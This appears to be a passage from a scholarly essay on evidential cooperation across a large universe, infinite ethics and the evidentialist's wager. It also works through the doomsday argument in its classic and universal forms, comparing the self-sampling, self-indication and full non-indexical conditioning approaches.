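The argument starts from the premise that a very large universe contains many reasoners who think about such problems much as we do. They have different goals, and some of them care about what happens in distant places, including here. Each can sometimes do a lot for other people's goals while setting back their own only slightly. They cannot communicate or enforce a deal, so they are in the same position as the players in Hofstadter's game. Helping with other people's goals is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are helping with yours, and everyone can expect to end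 up better off.

Oesterheld imagines a person who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to reasoners elsewhere with other values. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives in a world full of interesting things and misery, and could easily relieve the misery. If the two reason alike, each has an evidential reason to serve the other's goals. Oesterheld concludes that all cooperators should in effect pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. You should even help people who could never help you, because doing so is evidence that others whom you could never help are helping you.

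Oesterheld takes up the question in Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin's footnote but does not build on the footnote or list their paper in the references. For the size of the universe, Oesterheld relies largely on the cosmologist Max Tegmark's *Parallel Universes* (2003).

Trade also requires partners who reason as you do but want different things. The novelist's exact duplicates share his values, so he has nothing to trade with them. Your choices may be evidence only about what near-copies of you choose. Oesterheld doubts this, because people with almost any values could use the same decision procedure. That shows that suitable partners are possible, but not that your choice is good evidence about theirs.

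Oesterheld's other reply is that the numbers are so large that weak evidence is enough. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of all agents are unconnected with you, but that a billion are connected, and that your cooperating raises the probability that each of these cooperates by 1 percentage point. You should then expect 10 million more cooperators. But large numbers also increase the loss from compromising. Your compromising is evidence that distant people who share your values are compromising too, and you lose something each time one of them does. Treutlein (2023) makes this precise in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. You gain only if the expected benefit from cooperators with other values exceeds the expected loss from those with your own. A larger universe multiplies both, so whether you gain depends on their ratio.

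One of Treutlein's examples has two value systems, and the benefit to each grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. If you think a distant agent is equally likely to have either set of values, the best symmetrical deal raises your expected benefit by about 41 per cent. If you give the other set only a 25 per cent chance, and agents who hold it give yours the same chance, the gain is about 5 per cent. At 10 per cent it is about 0.6 per cent. The gains fall quickly because you expect fewer partners and each gives you less. They fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when benefits grow with the logarithm of resources.

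The partners must also settle on the same deal without talking. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal. It is a natural choice for people who have to guess what the others will pick, but some subgroups may do better with a separate deal of their own.

A causal decision theorist rejects the argument, since nothing we do affects our duplicates in distant regions. Oesterheld points out that someone who expects to be copied tonight still has a causal reason to commit now to cooperating, because her commitment will affect the copies. That reason doesn't apply to our distant duplicates, who don't descend from us. But if the many-worlds interpretation is true, our future selves in other branches do descend from us, so even a causal decision theorist would have some reason to commit to cooperating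 with them.

### Infinite stakes

Evidential reasoning also reopens the problem of infinite totals. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, notes that we would probably need new physics to cause an infinite amount of good, whereas under evidential decision theory an infinite universe is enough. Suppose you can spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday, and infinitely many people very like you face the same choice. Carlsmith argues that your donating would be strong evidence that they all donate, so your choice counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. The researcher Carl Shulman has similarly argued that, for anyone who accepts this kind of reasoning, an infinite inflationary universe infinitely multiplies even the decision to eat a sandwich.

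Your choice doesn't determine what all your duplicates do, because infinitely many will donate and infinitely many won't, whatever you do. It is evidence only about the share who donate. But even a small increase in that share means infinitely many more lives saved and infinitely many more holidays lost. The methods for comparing infinite worlds worked well only when an act affected finitely many people, and here the gains and losses are both infinite. In an earlier essay, *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith observes that on this view every donation is an infinite donation and every paper cut is infinite pain, though saving a life is surely still worth a paper cut.

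David Manheim, who has written on the limits of value, proposes to renormalise, that is, to rescale values so that they are finite again. The obvious way to do this here is to compare outcomes per duplicate. The choice is then between one life and one holiday, just as it is if we ignore duplicates. This works well if everyone whose choice is correlated with yours faces the same decision. It is less clear how to rescale when two acts are evidence about different groups of people, and there may be no single correct way.

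You might avoid the problem by rejecting evidential decision theory, but Carlsmith replies that you should give it at least some probability. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by the philosopher William MacAskill with Shulman, Oesterheld, Treutlein and Aron Vallinder, argues that even a small probability can be enough reason to act on the theory. Suppose an altruist is 90 per cent confident in causal decision theory and gives the other 10 per cent to evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory favours one act by a single life. Evidential decision theory favours another by one life for each of 1,000 people whose choices correlate with hers. Weighted by her confidence, that is 0.9 lives for the first act and 100 for the second, so she should choose the second, although she thinks evidential decision theory is probably false.

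The wager assumes that we should hedge between theories of rational choice and that a life counts equally in both, and a committed causal theorist can deny either assumption. Its conclusion is also too strong in an infinite universe, because we would have to follow evidential decision theory in every such conflict if we gave it any probability above zero. Renormalising does not clearly help. If we rescale each theory's stakes separately, they become comparable again and the wager no longer favours the evidential theory. But if we measure both by frequencies, the causal stakes fall to zero, since no single act can change a frequency, and the wager favours the evidential theory even more strongly.

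### Where the research stands

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, has hosted much of this work, including Oesterheld's paper. CLR's *Overview* of the subject has headings up to 2025 but describes evidential cooperation as "not currently one of our research priorities". Many of the listed titles date from 2023, and several concern cooperation with distant AI systems. Treutlein's model leaves open what agents would do without a deal, which affects which deals count as fair. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how much one person's choice reveals about the choices of people with different minds and values. Oesterheld suspects that no simple rule exists, and that the answer will have to come from general theories of decision-making and of how agents should learn about a world that contains them.

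## Does our place in history show that civilisations rarely last?

About 60 billion people have been born so far. If humanity dies out soon, we were born at an ordinary point in its history, but if it spreads across the galaxy and lasts for millions of years, we are among the first of an enormous number of people. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie argued that our place in history is therefore evidence that humanity will end soon. This is the doomsday argument, and Knobe and colleagues ask what it implies if our civilisation is one of infinitely many.

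### The argument for one civilisation

Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, explains the reasoning with an urn. It holds either 10 balls numbered from 1 to 10 or a million balls numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and you think the two are equally likely. You draw one ball, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and 1 in a million if it holds a million, so it is now 100,000 times as likely to hold 10 balls as a million.

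Your birth rank is your position in the order of all human births. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, supposes that the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you were equally likely to have any rank, your rank of about 60 billion was a thousand times more probable with the smaller total. Someone who began with even odds should now be 99.9 per cent sure of the smaller total, and someone who gave it only a 1 per cent chance should now give it 91 per cent.

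The argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from everyone who ever actually lives, or from some other chosen class of observers. Norton's objection applies here, since no physical process drew you from that class. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, defends the assumption empirically. If you compare your country, blood type and hair colour with those of the world's population, you will probably find yourself mostly in the common categories. But this check covers only people we can already count, and the doomsday argument requires you to be typical of people who have not been born yet. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that the draw needs no mechanism. A game-show contestant facing three closed doors can give each a 1/3 probability of hiding the prize without believing that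 anyone placed it at random. On this view the equal probabilities express ignorance, and the dispute is about whether ignorance is enough to justify them.

### Two results for an infinite universe

Suppose that civilisations come in two sizes. Short-lived ones have N_S people in total, and long-lived ones, which may colonise a galaxy, have a much larger number, N_L. Their frequencies are f(S) and f(L), which add up to 1. We don't know these frequencies, so Knobe and colleagues start from a best estimate and update it on your birth rank. The chance of having exactly your rank is 1/N_S in a short-lived civilisation and 1/N_L in a long-lived one. Using Bayes's rule, they get a new estimate for f(S):

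(f(S)/N_S) / (f(S)/N_S + f(L)/N_L)

If we start with a probability of 1/2 that almost all civilisations are short-lived, and long-lived civilisations are a million times larger, our place in history raises that probability to 0.999999. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin conclude that almost all civilisations are short-lived, and call this "universal doomsday".

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin also calculate the chance that our own civilisation is short-lived. Before we consider our rank, this chance is lower than f(S), because a randomly chosen person is more likely to belong to a populous civilisation. It is N_S f(S) / (N_S f(S) + N_L f(L)), or about one in a million with the same numbers. Our rank is a million times more probable in a short-lived civilisation, so taking it into account brings the chance back up to f(S), which is 1/2.

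The two sizes always cancel in this way because every civilisation that lasts long enough has exactly one 60-billionth person, however long it continues afterwards. If half of these civilisations are short-lived, then half of all 60-billionth people live in short-lived ones. We therefore learn nothing about our civilisation in particular from our rank, although anything we learn about civilisations in general applies to us too.

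This affects which dangers should worry us more. An asteroid heading for Earth is what the paper calls a particular doom. Its orbit has no bearing on the fate of other civilisations, so our rank gives us no reason to think such an orbit more likely than astronomers estimate. But a general process of planet formation may determine how many asteroids a typical solar system has. If that number is large, civilisations everywhere tend to end early. This would be a universal doom, and our early rank makes it more likely. Similarly, our rank should make us more worried that exploding stars are deadlier than we believe, but no more worried that a certain nearby star will explode.

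### Updating theories instead of frequencies

Gerig agrees that most civilisations are probably short-lived, but objects to how Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin reach this conclusion. In their formula, f(S) is the chance that a civilisation picked at random is short-lived, whereas 1/N_S is the chance of having your rank if your own civilisation is short-lived. S means two different things, so the formula is not a proper use of Bayes's rule.

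The mistake is easy to see when the frequency is known. Suppose a fair coin decides each civilisation's fate, so that f(S) is exactly 1/2. The formula would still raise it to 0.999999, though your birth rank cannot show that nearly all civilisations are short-lived when we know that only half are. The result would also contradict the head count, since exactly half of the people with your rank live in short-lived civilisations.

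We should update our confidence in different theories about the frequency, just as we use coin tosses to judge between theories about a coin's bias. Gerig considers two theories, that all civilisations are short-lived and that all are long-lived. The original formula is then correct if we replace the frequencies with our confidence in each theory. But these two theories are an extreme choice because they give all civilisations the same fate, which restores the classic argument at full strength.

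### How pessimistic should we be?

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, do the calculation for the whole range of possible frequencies. If a share f of civilisations is short-lived, the average civilisation has f N_S + (1 − f) N_L people. Exactly one of them has your rank, so the chance that a randomly chosen person has it is 1 / (f N_S + (1 − f) N_L). They use the slightly different evidence that you are among the first N_S people in your civilisation, which multiplies the chance by N_S under every theory and so doesn't change the result.

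Let x be the long-lived share, 1 − f, and let R be N_L / N_S. The chance of your rank is then proportional to 1 / (1 + x(R − 1)). If every value of x from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, its new expected value is the integral of x / (1 + x(R − 1)) divided by the integral of 1 / (1 + x(R − 1)), both taken from 0 to 1. The first integral is 1/(R − 1) − ln R/(R − 1)², and the second is ln R/(R − 1). Dividing them gives

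1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

If R is a million, this is about 7 per cent. It is also the chance that our own civilisation will last, because under each theory that chance is x. It was 50 per cent before we considered our rank, and under the classic argument it would have fallen to about one in a million. The size of long-lived civilisations has little effect on this chance. If R is a billion, it is still almost 5 per cent.

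The result is milder because your rank can favour one theory over another by a factor of at most R. Theories on which almost no civilisation lasts gain the most, but they had little probability to begin with because they cover only a tiny part of the range from 0 to 1. Most of the 7 per cent comes from a few optimistic possibilities. The same calculation gives an even chance that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 civilisations last, and only a 5 per cent chance that most do.

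The answer also depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Gerig and colleagues consider several independent threats and treat every survival rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each threat. With two threats and an R of a million, our chance of lasting falls from 25 per cent to about 1 per cent. With three, it falls from 12.5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

They then suppose that half of all civilisations survive each threat, but that nobody knows how many threats there are. Two different probability distributions over that number each give about a 40 per cent chance of survival before the update. (The paper says 80 per cent, but its formulas give about half that.) If the probability of facing many threats falls off steeply, as in a bell curve, our chance after the update is between 2 and 3 per cent. If it falls off more slowly, by a quarter with each extra threat, and R is a billion, our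 chance is about 4 in a million. Small differences in the probabilities we give to very unlikely, very pessimistic theories can therefore determine the result. Gerig and colleagues think a flat starting distribution is reasonable given our ignorance, but ignorance is not clearly a reason to prefer it to the others.

### Is your existence evidence too?

So far, we have not counted our existence as evidence for any theory. Under the self-indication assumption, it is evidence for theories on which more people exist, so we multiply our confidence in each theory by the number of people it implies, or by the number per unit of volume if the universe is infinite. A theory with a long-lived share of x gains a factor of 1 + x(R − 1). Taking our birth rank into account then divides by the same factor. This returns us to our original beliefs, so both the classic and the universal doomsday arguments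 fail.

Olum defends this with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By doomsday reasoning you should be 99 per cent sure of heads. But if an experimenter had instead used the coin to decide whether to pick ten or a thousand volunteers at random from a large pool, being picked would be evidence for tails. Your low room number would then bring you back to even odds. Olum argues that our existence is like this, since nothing guaranteed that we in particular would be born. One doubt about the comparison is that a volunteer who isn't picked still exists, while there is no pool of people waiting to be created.

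Knobe and colleagues set the self-indication assumption aside because of a case Bostrom devised. In it, physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother with the deciding experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Olum had earlier accepted the philosopher's reasoning, but suggested that we might give less initial credence to theories that describe larger universes. In their 2013 paper, Gerig and colleagues say that they disagree among themselves about the assumption. They reject it only to see what follows, so their 7 per cent figure is conditional on rejecting it.

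The presumptuous philosopher may also be the wrong test. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, distinguishes theories that differ in the size of the universe from theories that differ in how densely observers fill it, and universal doomsday is about density. Neal takes the astrophysicist Leonid Marochnik's 1983 theory that planets like Earth form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy, and imagines that a few intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star. Those in the Sun's atmosphere learn that we exist, but don't know whether the Sun is in the zone. If the zone contains 5 per cent of the galaxy's stars, our presence is 20 times more probable if such planets form everywhere, so the star-beings become less confident in the narrow-zone theory. We have the same information as they do, so we should agree with them and treat our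 own existence as evidence.

Someone who accepts only the self-sampling assumption can also agree with the star-beings, by putting them and us in the same reference class. But then the star-beings must have favoured the narrow-zone theory before they looked at any planets, just because it makes beings like them a larger share of all observers. That reasoning seems as presumptuous as that of Bostrom's philosopher.

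Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, proves that two attractive principles, combined with two weaker ones, are inconsistent unless the number of copies is fixed in advance. The first is that if you learn which copy you are, you should agree with an outsider who has the same information. The second is that waking up as one of the copies should not change the probabilities you would have given as an outsider. Rejecting the second principle leads to the self-indication answers, while keeping it leads naturally to those of self-sampling alone. Barlow adds that a plausible extension of self-indication would make us certain that the universe is infinite before we had observed anything.

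Gerig is one of two authors who try to keep the doomsday conclusion even if your existence counts as evidence. He argues that there are only finitely many possible people, so in a large enough universe all of them exist and a bigger population makes your existence no more likely. Nothing then offsets the evidence that your early birth rank gives against long-lived civilisations. But this argument requires people with different birth ranks and memories to all be instances of you.

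Simpson argues that the cancellation fails because the number of civilisations can vary as well as their size, and estimates the risk of human extinction at about 0.2 per cent a year. Simpson's calculation assumes that the total number of observers does not depend on how large civilisations grow. If civilisations are smaller, there must then be more of them, which makes early ranks like ours more common. A more natural assumption is that what happens to civilisations late in their history does not affect how many arise, in which case the cancellation still works.

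### Using everything you know

Neal would drop both assumptions. In "full non-indexical conditioning", your evidence is that someone exists with all your memories, however trivial, not that this person is you. The probability that such a person exists depends on how many civilisations reach your birth rank, but not on how long they last afterwards. Your rank therefore gives you no reason to expect doom for humanity or for civilisations in general.

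This method fails in the universe that Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin describe. If there are infinitely many duplicates of you, someone with your memories exists whichever theory is true, so the evidence cannot favour any theory over another. Even ordinary scientific observations would be uninformative. Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now, since a duplicate would require a universe larger than the observable one by a factor of roughly 10 to the power of 30 billion. Ignoring infinity may be sensible for everyday inference, but it sets aside the paper's main premise. We could instead compare how many people with your memories each theory predicts per unit of volume, but favouring theories that predict more of them amounts to the self-indication assumption again.

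Neal objects to doomsday reasoning mainly because it depends on whom we count. If archaeologists found that an extra 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, the odds that we will colonise the galaxy could double. If our distant descendants put computers in their brains and no longer counted as members of our class, the argument might not apply to them. Neal also imagines someone alone on South Georgia Island as an asteroid approaches the other side of the Earth. She knows she will be the last human to die, so by the same logic she should suspect that past populations were much smaller than historians say.

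Brewer and colleagues accept that conclusion in principle, but reply that she would know far more about past populations than we know about future ones, so the effect on her beliefs would be small. Their method takes Neal's evidence and adds the fact that you are the person with these memories. For humanity alone, this multiplies the probability of each possible total N by 1/N, as in the classic argument. They also consider the choice of class harmless, because counting the whole genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens* only adds another unknown, our species' share of the genus.

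This is true if that share does not depend on how many *Homo sapiens* there will be. But if the rest of the class has a fixed size M, the factor is 1/(N + M), which hardly depends on N when M is large. In an infinite universe, nearly everyone in the class belongs to other civilisations, so we can infer nothing special about our own future from our rank. If we apply the method of Brewer and colleagues to all civilisations together, the factor becomes one divided by their average population, as in the corrected universal argument. That average still depends on which of their members we count.
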